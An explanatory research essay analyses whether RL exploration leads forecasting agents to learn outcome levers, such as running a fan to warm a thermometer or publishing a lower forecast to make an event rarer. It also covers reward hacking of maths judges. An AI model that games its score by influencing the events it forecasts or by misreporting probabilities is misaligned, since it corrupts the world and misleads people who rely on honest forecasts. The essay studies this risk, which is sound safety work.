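# Does exploration in training lead predictors to discover influence over the events they forecast?

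## What does it mean for a predictor to discover influence over an outcome?

An automated forecaster takes a question about the future, such as whether a weather station will record more than 18°C tomorrow, and returns a probability. Its developers can train it by comparing the probability with the reading once the day is over, then adjusting the system so that later forecasts score better. Suppose the forecaster has a web search tool and controls a ventilation fan that blows warm air past the station's thermometer. It can now improve its score either by forecasting the weather more accurately or by running the fan and forecasting a warm day.

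How much using the fan can improve the predictor's score depends on the scoring rule. A common choice is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster that answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out. If the chance of passing 18°C is 30% with the fan off, the best forecast is 30%, which has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If the fan raises the chance to 95%, a forecast of 95% has an expected score of about 0.05.

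More generally, an accurate forecast of an event with probability q has an expected score of q(1 − q), which is largest when q is one half and zero when q is 0 or 1. Making the event more certain, in either direction, therefore improves the expected score of an accurate forecast. A weaker fan that raised the chance from 10% to 50% would worsen it from 0.09 to 0.25. Even the strong fan helps only if the forecast changes to match. With that fan running and the forecast still at 30%, the expected score is 0.47, more than twice as bad as leaving the fan alone.

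A human forecaster may have tried something similar. In April 2026 French police were investigating possible tampering with a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that an anonymous trader on Polymarket, a site where people bet on real-world events, staked $119 on an unusually warm 15 April. The trader made $21,398 after the sensor showed a spike that no other station in the area recorded. The bet depended on the reading at that one sensor, which is much easier to change than the weather. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that technicians from the French weather service inspected the station before its forecasting office filed a complaint. The cause of the spike was still unknown at that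 point.

An *outcome-scored predictor* is any system whose reward or loss depends on how its forecast compares with what later happens. An *outcome lever* is any action or forecast open to the predictor that changes the probability of the event. The fan is an obvious lever, but a published forecast can be one too. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the example of a traffic forecast that sends drivers onto other roads. Researchers call this *performative prediction*. The usual theory of scoring assumes that the forecaster cannot affect the event, a condition that Boeken and colleagues trace to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. Under that assumption, reporting the true probability gives the best expected score on a "proper" scoring rule such as the Brier score. Without the assumption, this guarantee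 can fail. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) analyses two classes of model in which a forecast shifts the true probability, and in both of them strictly proper rules stop rewarding honest reports.

A predictor "discovers" a way to influence an outcome when it uses that influence during training, scores better as a result, and finishes training more likely to use it again. The term doesn't imply that the predictor had any insight or plan.

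### Outcomes on record and outcomes still open

Whether a predictor can discover influence over an outcome depends on how it is trained. In supervised learning, developers train the model on past cases with recorded answers. For each case, the model outputs a probability, and the training procedure compares it with the recorded answer and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to bring the output closer. If the weather station recorded 16°C on 3 March last year, the model's output can't change that reading, so the model can lower its loss only by forecasting better.

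In reinforcement learning, the learner has no answer to copy. It has a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. It draws an action from this policy and then receives a number called the *reward*. One complete attempt, from question to reward, is a *rollout*. Training makes the actions in well-rewarded rollouts more probable. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of AI systems that surprised their makers, contrasts this trial and error with supervised learning, which passively maps inputs to outputs. Developers accept the extra difficulty because they often have only a judgment of the finished answer. In that case, a language model has no correct next word to imitate and must sample sequences of words to find out which score well (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*).

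*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that trains forecasters in this way on live events. At 20:00 each day, the system gives a language-model agent 500 questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be between 84 and 85°F. The agent must search the web at least once before giving a probability, and the system stores four rollouts per question. At 20:30 the next evening, the system retrieves the outcomes and rewards each rollout with the negative of its Brier score, so better forecasts get higher rewards.

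The search queries count as actions of the policy, so training changes how the agent searches as well as what number it reports. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) likewise says that, across the field, supervised fine-tuning fits the final forecast to labelled targets, while reinforcement learning can also change the steps in between. Using a lever such as the fan would be one of those steps. A search query has almost no effect on the weather in Dallas. But if the developers gave the same agent a tool for posting messages or placing orders, using that tool could start earning reward without any change to the reward function.

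However, using reinforcement learning does not by itself mean that the outcome is still undecided when the predictor makes its forecast. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also rewards an agent with the negative Brier score, and the agent searches, reads articles and runs code. But all 1,028 training events had resolved before training, and the agent sees only articles available by the date of each forecast. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses the same reward, also on resolved questions, with background information that the developers collected in advance. An agent trained this way might cheat by finding a leaked answer, but it cannot influence events that have already resolved.

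In supervised learning, the outcome is not always fixed before the model predicts it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) observe in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that when a supervised model keeps learning online, from data that arrive after its outputs, it may still be able to score better by changing those data. The name of the training method therefore matters less than whether the event is still undecided when the model acts and whether the training update can credit that action for a better score.

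### Present, revealed, pursued

Krueger and colleagues define terms for this. Their main example is a recommender system that developers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. The system could score higher by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would raise performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would learn the behaviour at above-chance levels, given enough capacity and training experience, and *hidden* otherwise. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it performs the behaviour.

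At the weather station, the forecaster has an incentive to run the fan if running it, with a matching forecast, improves the Brier score. Suppose the developers update the forecaster only by supervised learning, fitting its reported probability to the day's reading each night. Running the fan would still improve the score, but this update doesn't make the forecaster more or less likely to run it, so the incentive stays hidden.

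Now suppose they switch to reinforcement learning over the whole rollout, including tool calls. The station and the score stay the same, but the incentive is now revealed, because a rollout that runs the fan and forecasts a warm day scores higher than one that does neither, and training can strengthen both steps.

The forecaster may not pursue an incentive that training reveals. If the starting policy runs the fan once in a million rollouts and training stops after ten thousand, the finished forecaster will very likely not use the fan. If the policy runs it early and often during training, the finished forecaster may pursue the incentive by running the fan every evening. Krueger and colleagues list limited capacity, too little data and chance among the reasons a learner may not pursue a revealed incentive. Their experiments, in deliberately simple environments, showed that changing the learning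 algorithm can reveal an incentive even when the performance measure stays the same.

Much of the formal work on incentives concerns only whether an incentive is present. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw a decision problem as a causal diagram, mark the decision and the quantity to maximise, and ask what an optimal policy would do. Their "instrumental control incentive" applies when an agent can influence its utility through some variable. A related definition in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) requires a condition to hold for every optimal policy. In the weather station's diagram, one arrow runs from the fan to the reading and another from the reading to the score, so the diagram allows the incentive.

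The method is strongest when the answer is no. If the arrow from action to event is missing, as it is when developers train on resolved questions, no policy can gain by influencing the event. A positive answer is much weaker because it concerns an optimal policy, which by definition has already found everything worth finding. The diagram leaves out the learning algorithm, the starting policy and the number of rollouts, so it can't show whether training would find the same things. Krueger and colleagues raise this point about earlier work by Everitt and others, using the example of a supervised learner that would score better if it fitted its predictions to the test set. That incentive exists, but developers hide it by keeping the test set out of training.

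Training keeps pushing towards the optimum, so it seems that a capable learner with enough experience should eventually get there. But this could take a very long time if the learner hardly ever tries the action.

### Why developers make learners explore

Exploration means trying actions other than the ones that look best so far. Language models need it badly because the reward usually arrives only at the end of a long chain of reasoning, and the probability of sampling a correct chain shrinks exponentially with its length, as Yang and colleagues note. The model already produces some variety because it draws each word at random from its own probability distribution. Developers can add more by changing what training rewards.

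An *entropy bonus* is a term in the training objective that grows as the policy spreads its probability more evenly over possible actions. Developers use it to keep a policy from settling too early on one way of answering, although Yang and colleagues find strong results in the literature both with and without it.

A *count-based bonus* is extra reward for reaching states that the learner has seldom visited, and it shrinks each time the learner returns to a state. The bonus is appealing because it directs exploration towards less-visited states. *Count Counts* (2025), which applies the idea to reasoning in language models, criticises entropy methods for giving a policy no guidance about which states deserve more exploration.

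A learner gets a *curiosity reward* for reaching observations that its own model predicts badly or learns from. Developers use it to keep the learner exploring unfamiliar situations when the task rarely gives a reward. *CDE* (2025) gives a model a larger bonus for writing sentences to which it assigns low probability, and caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward.

None of these bonuses distinguishes a new way of reasoning about an event from a new way of affecting it. Dharna and colleagues describe a famous success of trial and error, AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game of Go against Lee Sedol in 2016, which was so unconventional that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. They argue that the same optimisation process also produces the exploits in their collection. If so, developers cannot simply choose to get such successes without the exploits, though more exploration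 would not necessarily produce more of both.

### Two steps to a learned lever

The question for forecasters is whether a method that developers choose to improve capability also makes influence more likely. That depends on whether the method makes the learner more likely to ever try a way of influencing the outcome during training, and whether training reinforces it once tried.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) study a related problem, *reward hacking*, in which a model earns high reward in a way its designers did not intend. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems with another language model as the judge, and such judges sometimes accept a lone bracket as a correct answer. They note that training can reinforce a trick of this kind only if the policy samples it and the judge then rewards it. The original model produced tricks in only 19 of 174,760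 responses, and control runs without planted tricks showed no exploitation within 300 training steps. When the researchers planted tricks in an earlier stage of training, the model did sample them, but exploitation took hold only in some of the runs on hard problems and in none on easy ones, even where judges were accepting several tricks per step. An accepted trick stands out more on a hard problem, where it is often the only rewarded answer in its group, than on an easy one, where many correct answers are also rewarded. *SimHack* (2026) gives another reason to consider sampling and reinforcement separately, because it found that a policy that hacks more often at the start of training does not necessarily reach the point where hacking dominates any sooner.

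The first step applies directly to forecasters, since it mostly involves counting rollouts. Eight days of training in FutureWorld produce 16,000 rollouts. Han and colleagues could not retrieve an outcome on time for about 36% of questions, which would leave roughly 10,000 rollouts with a score. A policy that uses some means of influencing outcomes once in a million rollouts has about a 1% chance of using it in any of those 10,000. If an exploration bonus made the policy use it ten times as often, the chance would be about 10%.

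The second step carries over less well. A judge of mathematics answers marks each answer separately, whereas all four rollouts on a FutureWorld question are scored on the same event. FutureWorld trains with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each rollout against the others on its question. Suppose one of the four runs a fan and the station reads warm as a result. That reading affects the score of every rollout in the group, so the one that ran the fan scores higher only if it also forecast a warm day. A rollout that left the fan alone and happened to forecast warmth would gain just as much.

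## How does a rarely tried action become a habit?

If an event has an even chance of happening without interference, the honest forecast is 0.5, which has a Brier loss of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Suppose the predictor can raise that chance to 0.95, for example with the fan at the weather station. If it does so and forecasts 0.95, its expected loss is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The two steps together reduce its expected loss by 0.2025.

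Using the lever alone gains nothing. A forecast of 0.5 still loses 0.25 on either outcome, however likely the lever has made one of them. The expected losses for three forecasts are:

| Forecast | Loss without the lever | Loss with the lever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.4525 | 0.0475 |

The difference between the two columns is 0.9 × (f − 0.5), where f is the forecast, so using the lever improves the score when the forecast is above 0.5 and worsens it when the forecast is below. If a policy scatters its forecasts evenly around 0.5 whether or not it has used the lever, these effects cancel and training does not favour the lever on average. Raising the forecast without using the lever makes the score worse. The learner must vary both together, so that its forecasts tend to be higher in rollouts where it uses the lever.

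How rare this combination is depends on how the predictor produces its forecast. A simple learner that picks the lever 1% of the time and, independently, a high forecast 1% of the time will try the pair once in 10,000 rollouts. A language-model agent writes its forecast after its tool calls, with those calls in view. If the model has learned that warm air raises a thermometer reading, it may forecast higher as soon as it has run the fan, and then the pair is about as common as the lever itself. The match need not be good at first, either. The lever with a forecast of 0.6 already gains 0.08 over the honest forecast, and training can then move the forecast towards 0.95 as it would for any event that turns out to be likely. (Where the published forecast itself moves the event, a single number does both jobs.)

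### Waiting for the first sample

GRPO is a policy-gradient method. Such methods adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. They estimate that direction from the actions the policy samples. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) describes the limiting case, where rewards are available only in a few states and the policy never visits them. The policy's gradient is then zero, even if another policy would earn far more reward.

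If a policy uses a strategy with probability p, the strategy appears at least once in a training step of n rollouts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Lyu and colleagues used 256 rollouts per step in their mathematics runs, eight on each of 32 problems. At that size, a strategy with a probability of 0.1% appears in about 23% of steps, and one with a probability of 1% appears in about 92%. Over all 300 steps, or 76,800 rollouts, the 0.1% strategy would appear about 77 times if its probability stayed the same.

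A fan that an agent can operate with one tool call is about as easy to discover as a lever could be. An agent starts out much less likely to use a lever that takes several steps. If it has to find a tool, call it with the right setting and then raise its forecast, and it does each of these one time in ten, it completes the sequence once in a thousand rollouts. With six such steps, it does so once in a million. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves a similar result for a chain of states with the reward at the far end. If the policy has less than a one-in-four chance of taking the right action in each state, the gradient shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain.

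### From one sample to a higher probability

Once the lever appears, we can model the predictor as choosing either to use the lever and forecast 0.95 or to forecast 0.5 honestly. A softmax policy gives each option a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If the honest option's score is fixed at zero and the lever option's score is θ, the probability of using the lever is p = e^θ / (1 + e^θ), and θ is the logarithm of the odds of using it.

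After each rollout, the plain policy gradient changes θ by the product of three things: a learning rate η, the reward minus some baseline b, and the rate at which the log-probability of the sampled option changes with θ. That last rate is 1 − p when the policy has sampled the lever and −p when it has sampled the honest forecast. Weighting each case by how often it occurs gives the average change in θ:

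η × [p(1 − p)(R_lever − b) − (1 − p)p(R_honest − b)] = η × p(1 − p) × Δ

Δ is the gain of 0.2025, and the baseline has cancelled out. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the same rule for any number of options. Each option's score moves by its probability times the gap between its reward and the policy's average reward. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) uses the same p(1 − p) rate to simulate how language models improve on individual prompts.

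A rare option is at a disadvantage twice over. The policy seldom samples it, so its score rises slowly, and a given rise in the score adds little probability while p is small. Combining the two effects gives

dp/dt = ηΔ × p²(1 − p)²

While p is small, this is close to ηΔp², and the solution is 1/p(t) = 1/p₀ − ηΔt, where p₀ is the starting probability. The action stays rare for a long time, then quickly becomes common after roughly 1/(ηΔp₀) steps. In *A Short Note on Soft-max and Policy Gradients in Bandits Problems*, Walton (2020) studies a problem with many options and finds that the bound on how fast the policy improves also depends on a squared probability, that of the best option.

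The natural gradient rescales the update so that the size of a step is measured by the change in the policy's probabilities rather than in its scores. With two options, it divides the plain gradient by p(1 − p). This cancels the factor that made learning slow when the lever was rarely pulled, so θ rises by ηΔ and the odds of pulling the lever grow by the same proportion at every step. Going from p₀ to one half takes ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) / (ηΔ) steps, which grows only as the logarithm of 1/p₀.

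With a learning rate of 1 and the gain of 0.2025, the two rules give:

| Starting probability | Share of 256-rollout steps in which the lever appears | Steps to 50%, plain gradient | Steps to 50%, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | about 530 | about 23 |
| 0.1% | 23% | about 5,000 | about 34 |
| 0.01% | 2.5% | about 49,500 | about 45 |

An action that starts out ten times rarer takes nearly ten times as many steps to become a habit under the plain gradient, but only about eleven extra steps under the natural gradient. The step counts themselves depend on the learning rate, so they mean little on their own. The calculation also assumes that there are only two options, that the gain never changes, that small updates accumulate smoothly, and that every update equals its exact average, as if the learner had unlimited rollouts.

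The last assumption is the least realistic for the natural gradient. A learner that has only samples must divide each reward by the probability of the action that produced it, so a rare lever gets a very large update if it is sampled and none if it isn't. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) prove in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* that the sampled natural gradient can settle permanently on a worse action. Each time the policy samples an action, it becomes more likely to sample it again, so it may never try the better one. The sampled plain gradient is slower but does converge to the best action. Their theorem covers a single decision with noise-free rewards, a much simpler problem than forecasting. Still, it means the logarithmic times in the table are a best case, which a real learner would reach only if it happened to sample the lever early.

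Methods for training language models fall somewhere between the two rules. Mei, Dai and colleagues note that PPO, the source of GRPO's clipped update, is often interpreted as a form of natural gradient. A neural network also shares its parameters across questions, so reward for running the fan on a Dallas question may make the policy more likely to run it on a Chicago question. The two-option calculation leaves out this effect, which could make take-off much faster.

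### A lone success in a group

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training pushes the policy towards or away from that rollout.

Suppose a group has G rollouts, of which G − 1 earn the same reward and one earns δ more. The lone success is δ(G − 1)/G above the group's average, and the sample standard deviation is δ/√G. Dividing one by the other gives an advantage of

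(G − 1)/√G

The gain δ cancels, so in a group of eight the better rollout gets an advantage of about 2.47 whether it was better by 0.2 or by 0.0002. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) derives a formula that gives −2.47 for a single failure among equal successes. Some implementations use the population standard deviation instead of the sample standard deviation, which changes 2.47 to 2.65. The cancellation fails only when δ is comparable to the tiny constant that programmers add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. That constant is one millionth in the software Wang (2026) used in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*.

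The lever example fits this formula well because seven rollouts forecast 0.5 and earn identical scores whatever happens. The eighth uses the lever and forecasts 0.95. With probability 0.95 the event happens and that rollout's advantage is +2.47. Otherwise it scores worse than the rest and its advantage is −2.47, so the average is 2.23. If the trainer only subtracted the mean, the average would be 7/8 × 0.2025, or about 0.18.

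Suppose a much weaker lever raises the event's chance from 0.5 to just 0.6, and the predictor forecasts 0.6. The gain is 0.01, about a twentieth of the gain from the original lever. That rollout scores higher than the other seven 60% of the time and lower 40% of the time, so its average normalised advantage is 0.2 × 2.47, or about 0.5. This is only about four and a half times smaller than the original lever's average advantage.

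Wang gave language-model agents a small reward for predicting their next observation while they did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. Completing a task earned a reward of 10, while prediction could add at most 0.1 per attempt. But when every attempt in a group failed, little else differed between attempts. Normalisation, which divides by the standard deviation, then scaled the small differences in prediction reward up to the size that differences in task success would have in other groups. All eleven runs that kept both the prediction reward and the normalisation collapsed. In ALFWorld, the agents ended up predicting almost perfectly and completing almost no tasks. Reducing the prediction reward's weight tenfold did not help, but removing only the division by the standard deviation restored performance to the level of agents without the prediction reward. These agents could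 make their observations predictable through where they went and what they did, so they had far more influence over their score than most forecasters have. Normalisation would still amplify small reward differences in the same way for a forecaster.

Normalisation doesn't make the policy try the lever more often. While the lever is so rare that a group of G samples almost never contains it, the chance of a lone success is about G × p. The average push is therefore still proportional to p, and take-off time still grows as one over the starting probability. Larger groups weaken this dependence. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that for right-or-wrong rewards the average update approaches √(p(1 − p)) as the group grows. Take-off time would then grow roughly as one over the square root of the starting probability, which is between the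 growth rates for the plain and natural gradients.

### Dropping the standard deviation

A variant of GRPO, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the mean but leaves out the division. A lone success then has an advantage of δ(G − 1)/G, so small gains stay small. Dropping the division reduces the advantage by a factor of about √G/δ. For right-or-wrong rewards, where δ is 1, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the reduction at nearly 3 for groups of eight and up to 10 for groups of 64 to 128. Brier gains are usually well below 1, so the reduction is much larger for a forecaster. In groups of eight, it is about 14 for a gain of 0.2 and about 280 for a gain of 0.01. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that leaving out the division weakens learning on problems that only one sample in the group gets right. A developer worried about levers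 would welcome that effect.

Developers of forecasters have a separate reason to drop the division. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict yes-or-no outcomes and found that standard GRPO made them extremely overconfident. In a synthetic test with known probabilities, the models forecast the lowest available value for every category with a probability below one half and the highest for every category above it. Without the division, the forecasts were well calibrated. The same pattern appeared when they trained a four-billion-parameter language model to predict the results of gene-editing experiments.

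A group of eight rollouts shows how this arises. Suppose that none of them uses the lever, seven forecast 0.5 and one forecasts 0.95. The overconfident rollout scores better than the others half the time and worse half the time, but its losses are far larger than its gains. Normalisation turns these results into advantages of +2.47 and −2.47, which average zero, whereas subtracting the mean alone would give an average of about −0.18. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore removes the penalty on extreme forecasts, which are the ones that make the lever useful. The more extreme the forecast, the more using the lever improves the expected score, and at a forecast of 0.99 the improvement is 0.44.

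*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* drops the division because it would dampen the large penalties from which a forecaster learns calibration. Ye and colleagues also drop it, and prove that subtracting the mean preserves the direction of the training signal for an honest forecast, while dividing can shift the probability that the forecaster learns to report. Their proof assumes that the rollouts' forecasts are independent of the outcome, given what the forecaster has read. That assumption fails if the forecaster has a working way to influence the event. Subtracting the mean then still points training towards higher expected reward, but the forecaster can now raise that reward by influencing the event.

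The division may not speed up take-off in practice, despite what the arithmetic suggests. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models on a puzzle in which a rare action was sometimes the right one. With the division, the models needed about one and a half times as many groups containing a success with the rare action before they learned that action, possibly because the division also amplifies groups in which the familiar action happens to stand out. The rewards were only 0 or 1, so the division had no tiny gains to enlarge. A forecaster with many small differences in Brier score might behave differently.

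### What stops take-off

Most rare strategies never become habits, even when they would raise the score, often because the groups contain nothing to compare. With a lever probability of 0.1%, about 99.2% of groups of eight have no rollout that uses the lever. If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero. Bay and Yearick estimate that this happens in 44% of groups of eight on a collection of more than 215,000 mathematics problems. Forecasters have fewer exact ties, because forecasts of 0.52 and 0.55 earn different scores. But those differences also widen the group's standard deviation, so a lever with a small gain gets a smaller advantage. The advantage of 2.47 is the maximum for a group of eight, and a rollout gets it only when the other seven earn equal rewards.

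Forecasters face a further difficulty when rollouts share an event, because a rollout that forecasts 0.95 without using the lever still scores well if another rollout uses it. The lever gains credit only because, over many groups, forecasts of 0.95 score well when one of the rollouts has used the lever and badly when none has. The lever therefore gains very little credit in a group where high forecasts are already common.

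A noisy payoff also slows learning. With the strong lever, a predictor that forecasts 0.95 beats the honest forecast 19 times out of 20, and the average gain exceeds twice its standard error after about four uses. With the weak lever, which gains 0.01, this takes about 380 uses. If the policy tries the weak lever with a probability of 0.1% and there are 256 rollouts per step, 380 uses would take nearly 1,500 steps. Until then, the policy may drift away from the lever by chance. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) finds that dividing by the standard deviation helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and tightly clustered, as the scores of similar forecasts on an uncertain event would be.

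The policy can also learn to forecast honestly before it learns to use the lever. Suppose it does careful research in 20% of rollouts, which lowers the expected loss from 0.25 to 0.20, and uses the lever with a matching forecast in 0.1%. Under the plain gradient, each option's score moves by its probability times its reward's margin over the average, so the push towards research is about forty times as strong as the push towards the lever. As research spreads, the average reward rises and the lever's margin shrinks. Mei, Xiao and colleagues give an example with three actions whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. If the policy starts with a 5% chance of the best action and a 1% chance of the second best, it is close to optimal after 100 iterations. If those two percentages are swapped, the policy first moves towards the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 iterations to leave it, even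 with exact gradients.

In the puzzles of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, this kind of competition made the rare action even rarer. A key usually opened a chest, but after it had failed twice, trying another tool was the better choice. The researchers controlled how often this switch appeared in the models' earlier training data. When it appeared in one in 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. Training kept rewarding the key and reduced the models' small probability of switching by between a quarter and a half.

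They found that a run's chance of learning the switch depended on the number of groups in which it would succeed, which they could estimate before training. The chance was 10% with about 10 such groups, 50% with 35, and 90% with 80. Group size mattered more than the total number of rollouts. With the same total, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch in groups of four, but only 1 of 10 did in groups of 256, because a second success in a group adds little to the first.

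These thresholds come from very small models in an artificial world, so they are only a rough guide to forecasters. They suggest that a short run in Han and colleagues' FutureWorld would probably not be enough to make a rare action a habit. A lever with a probability of 0.1% would appear in about ten of the roughly 2,560 groups that get outcomes on time in eight days of training, and not every appearance would be rewarded. Repeating a puzzle helped runs start learning, but a developer cannot repeat a question about a live event, which happens only once. However, most of the puzzle runs that learned to switch did so for all nine types of obstacle at once, including cases where they had almost never tried it. A forecaster that learned to use one sensor's fan might likewise use other fans it had never tried.

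Longer training can change whether a run learns a rarely tried action. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used four or eight times the original training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the one-in-232 switch.

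## How does random variation in forecasts reveal their effect on events?

A published forecast can influence an event without any separate action by the predictor. In a standard example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples that work in opposite directions. A high predicted risk of readmission can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital, while a prediction of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. In settings like these, a predictor can change the event just by reporting a different number, as a language model often does when it draws its forecasts at random.

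### The honest forecast and the best-scoring forecast

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.2 + 0.5p when the published forecast is p. A forecast of 0 leaves the event with a 20% chance, and a forecast of 1 raises the chance to 70%. Only a forecast of 0.4 matches the probability it produces, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Its expected Brier loss is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. For any forecast p, the expected loss is

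(0.2 + 0.5p)(1 − p)² + (0.8 − 0.5p)p² = 0.2 + 0.1p

The expected loss is lowest at p = 0, where it equals 0.20. The best-scoring forecaster therefore gives the event no chance of happening, although it still happens one time in five. This forecast is wrong, but it makes the event rarer and so easier to predict, which lowers the loss by more than the error raises it.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives a general theory of such cases. Its *distribution map* takes a model's parameters and returns the distribution of data that results from using the model. A model's *performative risk* is its expected loss on that data, and a *performative optimum* is a model that minimizes this risk. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that the stable model brings about. In the example, 0.4 is stable because it is the best forecast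 for an event that happens 40% of the time, but the optimum is 0.

Ordinary retraining leads to the stable forecast. A developer who starts by publishing 0 sees the event happen 20% of the time and retrains the model to forecast 0.2. The event then happens 30% of the time, and further retraining moves the forecast to 0.3, then 0.35, and on towards 0.4. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges when the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with some minimum curvature) and the data respond weakly enough to the model. For a single forecast with a Brier score, "weakly enough" means that the event's probability moves by less than the forecast does.

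Once the forecast reaches 0.4, the incoming data give no reason to change it, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers. A developer can confirm that a model is stable using only the data its use produces. To confirm that it is optimal, they would need to know how every other model would perform on the data its own use would produce, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*.

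There may be no honest forecast. At least one exists whenever the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, a result that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace to papers from 1954. Boeken and colleagues give an example where the response is not continuous. Officials order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak exceeds one half. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, which otherwise always happens, so every forecast is wrong.

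Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to lower performative risk. *Learning* means fitting current conditions better, and *steering* means moving conditions to where the loss is lower. Changing a forecast from 0.4 to 0 fits current conditions worse, and would raise the loss from 0.24 to 0.40 if the event still happened 40% of the time. But the new forecast also halves the event's probability, which brings the loss down to 0.20. Steering therefore lowers the loss by 0.20, more than the 0.16 added by the worse fit.

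How much steering pays depends heavily on the strength of the influence. Perdomo and colleagues work through a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. If the chance moves by ε for each unit of forecast, the stable forecast lies μ/(1 − ε) from one half and the optimum lies μ/(1 − 2ε) from it, where μ is the coin's bias when the forecast is one half. Applying these formulas to events whose honest forecast is always 0.4 gives:

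| Change in probability per unit of forecast | Best-scoring forecast | Resulting probability | Loss saved over honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.388 | 0.399 | 0.0001 |
| 0.3 | 0.325 | 0.378 | 0.002 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

A forecaster with an influence of 0.1 gains almost nothing by steering events. Few forecasters have even that much influence over the events they predict. The example with 0.5 is an extreme case, which makes the arithmetic easy to see.

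With still stronger influence, the honest forecast can have the highest expected loss. If a forecast of p makes the event's probability 0.2 + 0.6p, the honest forecast is 0.5 and has an expected loss of 0.25, while forecasts of 0 and 1 each have an expected loss of only 0.20. Retraining still converges to 0.5. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove more generally that a stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model, even when the loss function is well behaved.

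### What a sampled forecast adds

In the earlier example, a forecast of p gives the event a probability of q = 0.2 + 0.5p. A supervised update treats the outcome as fixed, so it computes the slope of the expected loss as 2(p − q), which is zero at the honest forecast of 0.4, where p = q. This leaves out the forecast's effect on q. At a forecast of 0.4, the loss is 0.36 if the event happens and 0.16 if it does not, so the expected loss rises by 0.2 per unit of q. Since q rises by 0.5 per unit of forecast, this effect adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the slope. The full slope is therefore 0.1, and a slightly lower forecast would score better.

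The learner now draws its forecast at random, choosing 0.35 or 0.45 equally often. Because the event responds to the forecast, its chance is 37.5% after a forecast of 0.35 and 42.5% after a forecast of 0.45, and the expected losses are 0.235 and 0.245. If the chance were 40% either way, both expected losses would be 0.2425, so the difference of 0.01 comes from the forecast's effect on the event. Dividing that difference by the gap of 0.1 between the forecasts gives the missing slope of 0.1.

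A policy-gradient learner makes this comparison automatically, because it raises the probability of forecasts that score better than average. Its typical forecast drifts down from 0.4. At 0.2, the event's chance is 30%. Accuracy alone would pull the forecast back up, contributing −0.2 to the slope of the expected loss, but the event's response contributes +0.3. The total slope is 0.1 at every forecast in this example, so the drift continues to 0. The learner doesn't need a model of how people react to forecasts. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive is present for both learners, but it is hidden from the supervised update and revealed to the learner that samples its forecasts.

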